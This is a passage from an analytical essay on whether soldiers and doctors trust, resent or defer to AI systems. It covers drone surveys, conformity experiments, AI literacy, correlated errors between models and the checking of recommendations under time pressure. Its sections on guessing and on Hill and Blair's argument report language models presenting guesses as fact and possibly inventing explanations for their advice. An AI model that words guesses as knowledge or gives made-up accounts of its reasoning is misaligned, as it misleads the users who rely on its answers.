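Experience did not clearly change those preferences either. On average, drones made up 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Respondents with an above-average share were slightly keener on drones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had more personal contact with drone crews, the proportion who preferred drones or had no preference doubled, but this was not statistically significant either.

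People who had worked with drones objected strongly. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) argue that most controllers had hardly ever used drones and were naturally wary of the unfamiliar. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft in Iraq. They count one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft, but admit that the comparison is inexact because there were far more crewed aircraft.

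Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) also criticize the sample in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. The observers weren't qualified to direct a strike. Macdonald and Schneider also found respondents by asking earlier ones to suggest others, which can fill a survey with like-minded friends. And about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, so for some respondents, drones may have been a rival to their own profession.

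Anderson and colleagues also point to what controllers did in battle. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning near enough to injure friendly troops, and some landed within 25 metres of them. Controllers were therefore relying on drones in the situation where almost 90% of the survey's respondents had wanted a pilot overhead. But controllers can rely on drones without trusting them if they have nothing better. A Reaper's missile also has a much smaller blast than the bombs that fighters usually carry, so a controller could prefer to have a pilot overhead and still ask for the drone. Most of the nine authors fly drones or work with them, and had their own professional standing to defend.

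### Pilots and their services

Pilots' resistance is better documented in what armed forces buy than in what individual pilots feel. In a 2008 speech to Air Force officers, the US defence secretary Robert Gates said getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth", because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. At a Hoover Institution event, Schneider said the services choose which technologies to buy mainly on the basis of "service identity", the way each service sees itself and the wars it expects to fight. That identity rests mostly on crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles. In their 2025 book, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald call such identities "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning".

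Robert Coventry, reviewing the book in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), objects that it almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator drone. This is a serious gap because the CIA has no fighter-pilot traditions to protect. If it took up drones faster than the Air Force for the same kind of mission, that would support the identity explanation; otherwise, ordinary problems with money and technology would look like the better explanation.

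There is very little direct evidence on whether officers resent programs that rank targets, and even a good history of purchasing would not show it. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* reported in 2020 that only 11 of 287 AI research components in the US military's science budget mentioned the word "trust". Counting a word is a rough method and the figure is old, but resentment has had even less attention. The recent experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel tested whether people followed or accepted advice, which soldiers can do even if they resent it.

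### Resentment or sound criticism?

People who introduce a new system have an interest in calling its critics resentful, because the label lets them avoid answering the criticism. The dispute over drones shows how misleading that label can be. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone's pilot sees sharp video of a small area but little of what surrounds it, while a pilot in a cockpit can see the whole battlefield. Anderson and colleagues, who defend drones, say that since 2001 Predator crews had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews got. Given these limits, a controller who preferred a fighter in 2014 may have been right.

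The medical questionnaires have a similar weakness, because they count some criticisms as threats to identity. Jussupow and colleagues' scale includes the fear that doctors using the system would be "less able to treat their patients well". One student wrote that physicians might stop thinking for themselves and not question the system's results, causing serious mistakes. The researchers classed this as a threat to professional capabilities, but it also describes automation bias. Moldt and colleagues' respondents agreed most with the identity-threat statement that AI would require doctors to keep updating their skills, which a doctor could believe without feeling threatened.

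People's annoyance with a machine can also be a response to a real fault, as when it performs badly and acts without being asked. In *The New Social Image* (2026), researchers showed 50 people videos of a workplace AI that was either competent or incompetent, and that either waited to be asked or took the initiative. Participants found it hardest to imagine working with the incompetent AI that kept taking the initiative, because its behaviour annoyed them.

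One way to tell criticism from resentment is to improve the system and see whether the complaint goes away. If drone pilots get a wider view and better training, and controllers who know this still refuse to use drones, the limited view was not their only objection. Another way is to keep the system the same and change only how people have to use it, as Ackerhans and colleagues did with the signature requirement. By that test, some of the discomfort is not about accuracy, though doctors may have good reasons to object to signing for a prediction they can't check.

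Resentment and sound criticism can go together, which the objection overlooks, though it is right about much of the evidence. On Strawson's account, resentment is justified when somebody has shown us too little regard. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, makes a similar point about the Luddites in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. These English textile workers, famous for wrecking machines, did not oppose technology, and some had invented machines to improve their own craft. Their resentment came with a reasonable objection, that factory owners wanted workers to assist the machines when the machines should have assisted the workers.

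### Rank in the cockpit

Intimidation can make people defer when they should object. Aviation psychologists call the difference in standing between a captain and the rest of the crew an "authority gradient". When it is steep, junior crew members may notice a mistake but fail to challenge it.

The standard example is the collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway in Tenerife on 27 March 1977, which killed 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft was the airline's chief 747 instructor. When he initially moved to take off, his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance, and the captain told him to request it. Air traffic control then gave them a route to fly after take-off but not permission to take off, and the captain went anyway. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the other 747 was clear of the runway. The captain said firmly that it was, and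 nobody pressed the point. Overlapping radio messages had also hidden a warning, so rank was only part of the cause.

The KLM crew raised doubts but dropped them when the captain sounded sure. An operator could do the same with software, questioning a recommendation and then dropping the objection when the system returns the same answer with a high confidence score.

Hawkins lists five sources of authority that researchers recognise in organisations: position, expertise, personal relationships, the power to coerce and the power to reward. He thinks that machines, which have no rank, get their authority mainly from expertise, because people defer to knowledge or ability that they lack. He also expects inexperienced leaders to defer more than an "old hand who damn well knows better". Both views are his opinions as someone who works with such systems, not research findings.

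Operators who fear the consequences of contradicting a system probably fear the people who will ask why they did, since a program can't damage their careers the way a captain can damage a first officer's. An organisation could make officers very reluctant to challenge even a modest program by requiring them to justify every override but never an acceptance.

People can defer to a machine without being intimidated by it. Hawkins's mother once took a paperback to a till, where the cashier told her it cost over a thousand dollars. When she said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the monitor. The cashier may not have felt outclassed. As Hawkins says, a cashier's job is to scan the book and report the price, not to question the computer.

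### The comparison with Milgram

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, a man in a lab coat told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to someone in another room. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know this. In one version, described in The Psychologist, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a milder form of the Milgram experiment, carried out in Poland. A professor instructed 20 participants, and a humanoid robot instructed another 20. According to Science in Poland, ethical rules now limit such studies to the first ten buttons, the last of which supposedly delivers a 150-volt shock. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no noticeable difference between them.

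That result is striking, but groups of 20 can reveal only large differences. If 18 people had obeyed the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot.

The experiment also provides little evidence about advice, because the robot gave instructions rather than recommendations. It spoke on behalf of a university whose staff had set up the experiment, so participants may have been obeying the university. Their obedience also does not show that they felt intimidated. Some psychologists think that Milgram's participants helped willingly because they believed in the value of the research, which would make them more like enthusiastic users of a new system than frightened ones.

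### Conformity to machines

Research on conformity is closer to decision support because it deals with opinions instead of orders. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains the usual distinction between two reasons people conform. In informational conformity, they think the others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they want to fit in or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing.

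Asking people twice can show whether they were persuaded or only gave way to social pressure. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, recreated Asch's set-up over video call, with six actors who gave identical answers and one real participant who spoke third from last. The participant answered aloud and then filled in an individual form. Someone who agrees aloud but writes something different has given way without being persuaded.

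Machines seem to persuade people about as well as other people do, but put less social pressure on them. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), participants chose between diagnoses after hearing from human or AI advisers. The more strongly the advice favoured one diagnosis, the more often participants chose it and the more confident they were, whether the advisers were human or AI. They still gave human advice more weight. The researchers had expected this and attributed it mainly to social influence, though they acknowledge that participants may have thought the humans were better informed.

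*Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a 2026 study of students who faced a robot's wrong answer to a maths problem, summarises earlier research. In that research, computers, robots and people had about the same informational influence, but normative influence was more common with people. Children under ten tended to conform to robots, while adults resisted in many studies.

These results suggest that most adults who follow machines do so because they think the machine may be right, rather than because they feel intimidated. Holbrook's participants, for example, rated a robot's ability well above their own before letting it change their minds about whom to kill. The two motives seem to overlap, because feeling outclassed is partly a belief about who is right. Intimidated people, unlike those who are merely persuaded, would be expected to give way even when their own evidence is good, but few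 of these experiments were set up to detect this difference.

Social pressure can also work differently with machines. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, gave 354 people a series of online judgement tasks with opinions from either an AI or humans. People who reported more experience of social exclusion conformed less to the AI, but no less to the humans. Because participants reported their own exclusion, something else about them may explain the difference.

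Participants in online experiments have no colleagues watching. An officer in a headquarters who contradicts a system also contradicts the general who ordered everyone to use it and the people at the next desk who have already agreed with it. Experiments with one person and one computer leave out this social pressure, so they will underestimate how hard it is to object.

### Avoidance

People who feel outclassed may stay away from the system. Jussupow and colleagues measured something close to this feeling with statements such as "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent." Participants who agreed more strongly were more resistant to the system, with a correlation of 0.49. In the paper's abstract, this correlation is negative, but the reported figures show that it was positive. Students scored higher than physicians on feeling personally threatened (2.8 against 1.9 on a six-point scale)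 and on resistance (3.6 against 3.1 on a five-point scale).

This seems to conflict with Hawkins's expectation that the inexperienced defer more, but both could be true. A medical student may not want Sherlock in the hospital but may also not dare to contradict it once it is there. No study has followed the same people from before such a system is introduced to after. Resistance in these surveys is also only an attitude to an imaginary product, which is very different from leaving a real one switched off.

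Huisman and colleagues' survey suggests that fear for their jobs makes radiologists slightly less willing to use AI. If 87% of the unafraid were willing, the reported odds imply that about 82% of the fearful were. Fear was more strongly linked to doubts about the career itself. Given what they knew about AI, 8% of respondents would not have chosen radiology again and 15% were unsure, and these doubts were much more common among the fearful.

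People intimidated by a machine may be more likely to defer to it when they can't avoid using it. A student can choose psychiatry instead of radiology, and a senior doctor can often ignore a program. An intelligence analyst ordered to use one has neither option, so intimidated analysts in armed forces would more often appear to agree with the program, or open it without reading its advice. An experiment could distinguish deference from avoidance by having officers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, and by letting half of them choose whether to see it at all.

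## Gaps in knowledge between people and machines

People who feel outclassed by a machine may be right about how good it is, or they may know too little about it to judge. Two gaps in knowledge can separate users from a system. The first is what they don't know about it, such as how it works, what its makers tested it on and where it tends to fail. A good briefing may narrow this gap. The second is that the system can reach conclusions its users can't follow, however much they know about software. Chess programs, for example, play moves that strong human players can't explain. A briefing will do little about this second gap, so users need some other reason to accept the system's answers.

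### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians whom Kahn and colleagues compared with West Point cadets came from a much larger experiment by two of the same researchers, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft-recognition task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They expected people with no experience of AI to be wary of its advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserved. This would be a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

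To measure experience, they asked whether people had heard about AI from friends or the news, had written code, and had used a particular application and recognised it as AI. They also set two quiz questions, which only 25 people got completely right. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The quiz counted for a fifth of the index, so the index measures exposure to AI more than knowledge of it.

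Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how often people would change their first answer after advice from an AI:

| Measure | Bottom of the scale | Peak | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise in the combined index is modest. Someone at the peak would change five more answers per 100 decisions than someone with no experience of AI. Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice picture wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got them all right.

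The 16% at the top is misleading because the published equation gives that figure for a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. For the highest scores people achieved, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no experience. It also puts the peak at about 0.42, although three-quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31. On that curve, the people most inclined to follow the AI had more experience of it than most of the sample, which isn't what "a little knowledge" suggests. The raw averages fit the theory better, since they peak near the middle of the sample, then decline and flatten out, but few people scored high enough to show what happens at the top.

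How often people changed their answers also doesn't measure automation bias, because the rates combine changes after correct advice with changes after wrong advice. The advice was right only about half the time on a two-way question, so it contained no information by itself, and people who mostly ignored it lost little. Calling the least experienced "averse" and the middle group "over-reliant" assumes a right amount of switching, which the rates don't show.

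For a more useful measure, in the study's appendix, Horowitz and Kahn took the people who had done badly during practice and counted how often changing an answer corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. The share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among those with the least experience of AI to nearly 70% among those with the most. Experience may have helped unskilled people decide when to take advice, although the measure leaves out the mistakes they left unchanged.

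General attitudes toward AI also affected how much people responded to information about the particular system. Respondents with above-average trust in AI changed their answers noticeably more often when they read that the algorithm had been extensively tested than when they read that it was still in testing. The description mattered less to less trusting respondents. Publishing good test results may therefore have less effect on the people an armed force most wants to persuade.

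### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

Later research on AI literacy, or what people know about AI as measured by a test, seems at first to contradict the rising part of this curve. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. They gave 234 students a 25-question test and asked how much of four writing assignments they would let a chatbot do. Each additional correct answer went with a 0.05-point drop in willingness on a five-point scale.

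Tully and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how AI works are keener on it because it seems magical to them. In another of their studies, people who scored low on AI literacy were keener on AI than others were, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

In an experiment with 1,006 people, the pattern reversed for tasks that needed no distinctly human trait such as humour or emotion. People who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for these tasks. Telling aircraft apart by their wings and tails is such a task, so this research is compatible with the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve but harder to reconcile with the falling part.

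*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed one of the seven studies by Tully and colleagues, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. People with lower AI literacy were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and depended on which other characteristics the statistical model adjusted for. Of the five, writing assistants are the most similar to the chat function in a system like Maven, so the link between lower AI literacy and greater use may not hold there.

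The literacy studies measured only whether people wanted to use AI, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. General knowledge about AI may not help much with spotting its errors. An officer can understand how neural networks learn without knowing that a particular program mistakes tractors for army trucks in snow.

### Guesses that sound like knowledge

A language model can word a guess exactly as it words a fact, so users of a chatbot may not be able to learn its limits from its answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models handle this choice between guessing and declining with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

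In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At its maximum effort setting, it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported guessing rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

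Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40 and declines the rest, so the user receives about 84 answers, of which 24 (28%) are wrong. The second guesses on 11% of the other 40, so the user receives about 64 answers, of which 4 (7%) are wrong. Both models can correctly answer the same number of questions, but an answer from the first is about four times as likely to be wrong.

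A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since any model could reach zero by declining every question. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The tests also measure recall of facts, so a military system that can search a database should guess less often. But an analyst who asks such a system about an unfamiliar radar still can't tell from the prose whether it found the answer or made it up.

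### Hill and Blair's argument

The other gap would remain even if a system never bluffed. Hill and Blair, who used Sherman's doubts about Grant to illustrate it, expect AI to give commanders good advice that they can't understand. Their argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will judge some strategic problems far better than people can.
2. The more creative a recommendation is, the harder it will be for commanders to grasp at once.
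3. An explanation can't convey the system's real reasoning in time, and commanders can't tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.
4. The enemy may be using AI well.
5. Commanders must therefore either act on advice they don't understand or reject it and risk defeat.

For the first two steps, Hill and Blair rely mainly on examples from games. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, an earlier program, AlphaGo, played a move that experts first took for a mistake but that helped it win. The move is now famous as "Move 37". AlphaStar mastered the computer war game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found very strange.

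#### From board games to war

War lacks most of what made those results possible. In Go, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and the winner is always certain. A program can play as many games as its developers can pay for and learn from the result of each one. StarCraft II is closer to war because players act at the same time and can't see everything their opponent does, but AlphaStar still practised on the same game it later had to win.

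No simulation fully reproduces a war, and a system trained in one learns what wins in the simulation. If the simulated enemy never jams radios, a plan that depends on radios will look excellent. Hill and Blair mention that AI can find patterns in millions of past wargames, but those would be patterns in how people play wargames. Victory is also harder to define in war than in Go, and political leaders may change their definition of it during the war.

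In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) gives a broader reason to doubt that AI will reinvent war as rifles and warplanes did, which many military writers expect. The gunpowder and aviation revolutions also required major changes beyond the weapons themselves.

These objections show that winning games is weak evidence that AI will be good at strategy, though they don't show that it will be bad. The first premise is most plausible for military problems that resemble games, such as scheduling aircraft or routing supplies, where planners know the rules and can measure the result. It is least plausible for a whole campaign, where Hill and Blair's argument depends on it most.

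#### Creative and incomprehensible

The second premise seems right about first impressions. But players studied Move 37 after the game and understood much of its purpose, so the example shows a delay in understanding, not a permanent barrier. Grant's plan was also unorthodox, but he could have explained it to Sherman in a few minutes.

Advice can be incomprehensible without being creative. A risk score that combines thousands of phone records may be impossible to follow and yet only match people to a familiar pattern.

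A commander who accepts that brilliant plans are often baffling may wrongly infer that a baffling plan is brilliant. Suppose that of every 100 plans a system proposes, 5 are baffling because they are brilliant and 10 are baffling because they are wrong. A baffling plan is then twice as likely to be wrong as brilliant. Nobody knows the real proportions for any military system, and Hill and Blair's examples can't be used to estimate them because all of them are successes.

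#### Explanations and time

Hill and Blair compare an AI's explanation of its own advice to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which satisfies a child but doesn't describe how the presents actually arrived. This is a fair warning about systems that write fluently. Wood adds that an explanation helps only people who already trust it, and thinks a system whose explanations turn out to be wrong may lose more trust than one that never offered any.

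A commander often doesn't need an accurate account of how a system reached its recommendation. If the system recommends crossing a river at a particular bridge because it is unguarded and can carry tanks, scouts can look for guards and engineers can assess the bridge. Those reasons can be sound even if the system reached its recommendation some other way. An accurate account matters more when the system can't give reasons that people can check, or when the plan depends on hundreds of small judgements taken together.

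The point about time and the point about creativity mostly apply to different situations. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act and needs a fast, accurate answer more than an original one. Strange and brilliant plans matter most in campaigns, which staffs usually plan over days or weeks. Hill and Blair cite a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which leaders slowed down to question an AI's logic, and treat the delay as harmful. It was harmful only if the advice was good and the leaders had no time to spare.

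A commander facing the final choice also has options besides following the system blindly or risking defeat. The commander can begin with the parts of a plan that are easy to reverse, have officers look for ways to defeat it, or ask the system for the best plan that the staff can check. That plan may be slightly worse than the one the system ranks highest, but the staff would be more likely to notice if it were going wrong. An enemy who follows a machine blindly runs the same risks, so a commander who refuses to do so is at a disadvantage only if the enemy's machine is right often enough.

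### Two systems that agree

Hill and Blair recommend checking machines' advice rather than obeying it blindly. Several independently developed systems would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would reach a commander only if the systems agreed. If they disagreed, people would investigate. They take the idea from field artillery, where a crew fires only if separate calculations of the aim match closely enough. Agreement between the systems would give commanders a reason to trust advice they don't understand.

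How good a reason depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two systems are wrong together. When both have the same error rate *p*, it simplifies to:

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

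Here *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one is just as likely to err whether or not the other does, and 1 if they always err together.

If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong 1 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.2% of the time.

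If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of cases. Each is wrong alone in 4.5% of cases, which leaves 85.5% in which both are right. They agree in 91% of cases, and an agreed answer is wrong about 6% of the time (5.5 ÷ 91).

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 questions | Both right | Systems disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
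|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 846 | 108 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 855 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10.0% |

When the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an answer they agree on is about five times as likely to be wrong as when their errors are independent. Users would also see fewer disagreements, which could make the systems look more reliable.

#### How independent are real systems?

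Correlations near 0.5 are realistic for language models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones. Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. On the easier questions, it was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families.

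Gorbett and colleagues got a similar result when they trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to agree more when they are wrong.

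Adding more systems helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models had been independent.

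A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, but the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

Asking one system the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check on its accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now old, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but they can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

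All these experiments used text questions, so they can't show how strongly the errors of two targeting systems would correlate. An armed force could find out by running both systems on the same cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. In 1,000 cases, the systems in the example would both be wrong about 10 times if their errors were independent and about 55 times if the correlation were 0.5. In only 100 cases, the expected counts would be about 1 and 5.5, and chance could easily hide the difference.

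The result might not hold in battle. Two systems that passed such a test could still agree that a column of inflatable tanks was real if both used the same satellite image.

#### What agreement would filter out

The artillery comparison has a similar weakness. Two crews that calculate an aim separately can catch each other's arithmetic mistakes, but if an observer gives both crews the wrong target position, their answers will match and the shell will miss.

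Hill and Blair also compare disagreement between AIs to the way gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell falls. But gunners can see how far and in which direction they missed. When two AIs disagree, the disagreement doesn't show what the correct answer is, and both may be wrong if there are more than two possible answers.

Requiring systems to agree would also tend to remove the brilliant, unorthodox plans that the argument is about. If one system finds such a plan, the others may well recommend something conventional. The disagreement would send the plan to a human commander, who on Hill and Blair's account can't understand it and would probably reject it. Agreement works better for narrow questions, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, than for strategies, since two good strategies for the same campaign can look completely different.

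Comparing two systems' answers has some value for narrow questions. If each system is wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the answers they agree on are wrong 6% of the time. In 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 90. Checking those 90 would expose 45 of each system's 100 mistakes, but would miss the 55 that both systems make.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

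People can catch some machine errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. In some of their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this check.

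Mathematics has a much stronger check. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof is a good example of the alien creativity that Hill and Blair expect.

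OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so nobody has to take the proof on trust. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A mathematician who can't see why the construction works can still know that the theorem is true, provided that Lean works properly and the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. A person still has to understand that statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

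This method works even for arguments too long for anyone to hold in mind. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Checking a proof is better than relying on agreement between models because it doesn't require the models to be independent. If ten models make the same mistake, they will agree on a false claim, but Lean will reject a proof that uses that claim as a step. The check is possible because the proof and the rules contain everything that determines whether the proof is valid.

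Software can verify parts of a military plan, but not the whole plan. It can confirm that a column has enough fuel, that a gun can reach its target, that two flights won't cross at the same height, or that a route avoids every hospital on a list. Each result holds only if the inputs are true. For example, a program might prove that a column will reach the river in nine hours if the bridge is standing and the enemy's reserves stay where they are. The commander can accept that calculation without understanding it, but still has to send someone to check the bridge, and the reserves may move overnight.

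## Gaps in time: speed, delayed results and length of experience

Lack of time affects trust and reliance in several ways. Advice can arrive faster than people can check it, so they act on it unchecked. A commander, for example, can send someone to check a bridge only if there is time to wait for the answer. Results can arrive so late that users can't tell good advice from bad. Developers can also change a system before its users have learned how it behaves, so that their trust is based on outdated experience.

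### More recommendations than anyone can check

Suppose a system produces 80 strike recommendations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 12 of them, which leaves 68 unchecked. If the system is right 90% of the time, about eight of the 80 are wrong, and 12 picked at random will include only one or two of those on average.

If the reviewer approves the other 68 without checking them, about seven mistakes get through every hour. Holding them back creates a queue of 544 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Giving all 80 equal attention leaves 45 seconds for each, which may be too little to catch any mistakes. Checking all 80 properly every hour would take seven reviewers.

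A reviewer can catch more mistakes by checking the 12 recommendations with the lowest confidence, if the system reports it, than by checking 12 at random. If those 12 contain five of the eight mistakes, the reviewer would catch about four times as many. But this relies on the system's confidence being lower where it is more likely to be wrong, and the reviewer will still miss mistakes in high-confidence recommendations.

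If the reviewer approves everything left unchecked, an investigator reading the log could easily mistake lack of time for trust.

Speed could do harm even if every recommendation were correct. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have often shown restraint partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky accepts that a determined army might cause as much destruction without the software.

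### Does hurry make people defer?

Rushed people may follow a machine's advice more, or they may ignore it because reading it takes time. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints can either worsen automation bias or reduce it.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, with and without AI advice and time pressure. Wrong advice led the experts to abandon correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The experts also leaned towards wrong advice that matched their own mistakes, and time pressure seemed to weaken that tendency.

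These results are tentative because there were only 28 participants. A short deadline in an experiment also differs from a twelve-hour shift with a growing queue, where fatigue and complaints from superiors add to the pressure.

Some decisions have to be made too quickly for anyone to check the system. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew have less than five seconds between alarm and impact, and the ship is lost because the captain has set its Aegis combat system to wait for an operator's permission. Montgomery argues that policy-makers who insist on human judgement have assumed there will be time for it.

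The captain in that story had to decide before the attack, when choosing Aegis's settings, whether to trust it. Letting it fire without permission would have made it an autonomous weapon for as long as the setting lasted. The story is also one-sided because the machine is right about the missiles, and if it were wrong, the same setting could kill a planeload of passengers.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

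Operators had more time than that in two real cases of mistaken identity. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army, which leaned towards trusting its machine, with the US Navy, which leaned towards trusting its people.

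*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, says the Patriot operators had time to examine the tracks and conclude that these were not missiles. They could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight, but the article says they did neither because the Army had trained them to trust the system instead of questioning it.

The official British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado broadly agrees, but found that the Patriot crew had only about one minute. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were the target. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot. The inquiry also blamed the system's classification criteria, the battery's isolation from other units and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment.

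The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A check that forced a pause might have saved the aircraft, even if nobody had questioned the software's classification. But the same pause could have led to the crew's deaths if the track had been a real missile.

Patriot's successes were also poor evidence about this kind of mistake. According to *Developing AI Trust*, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged in 2003, but a system with a true success rate of 72% would do the same about one time in 20. The interceptions also gave no information about how often Patriot would mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Army had tested for that error with a few live interceptions, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of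 missions in the war.

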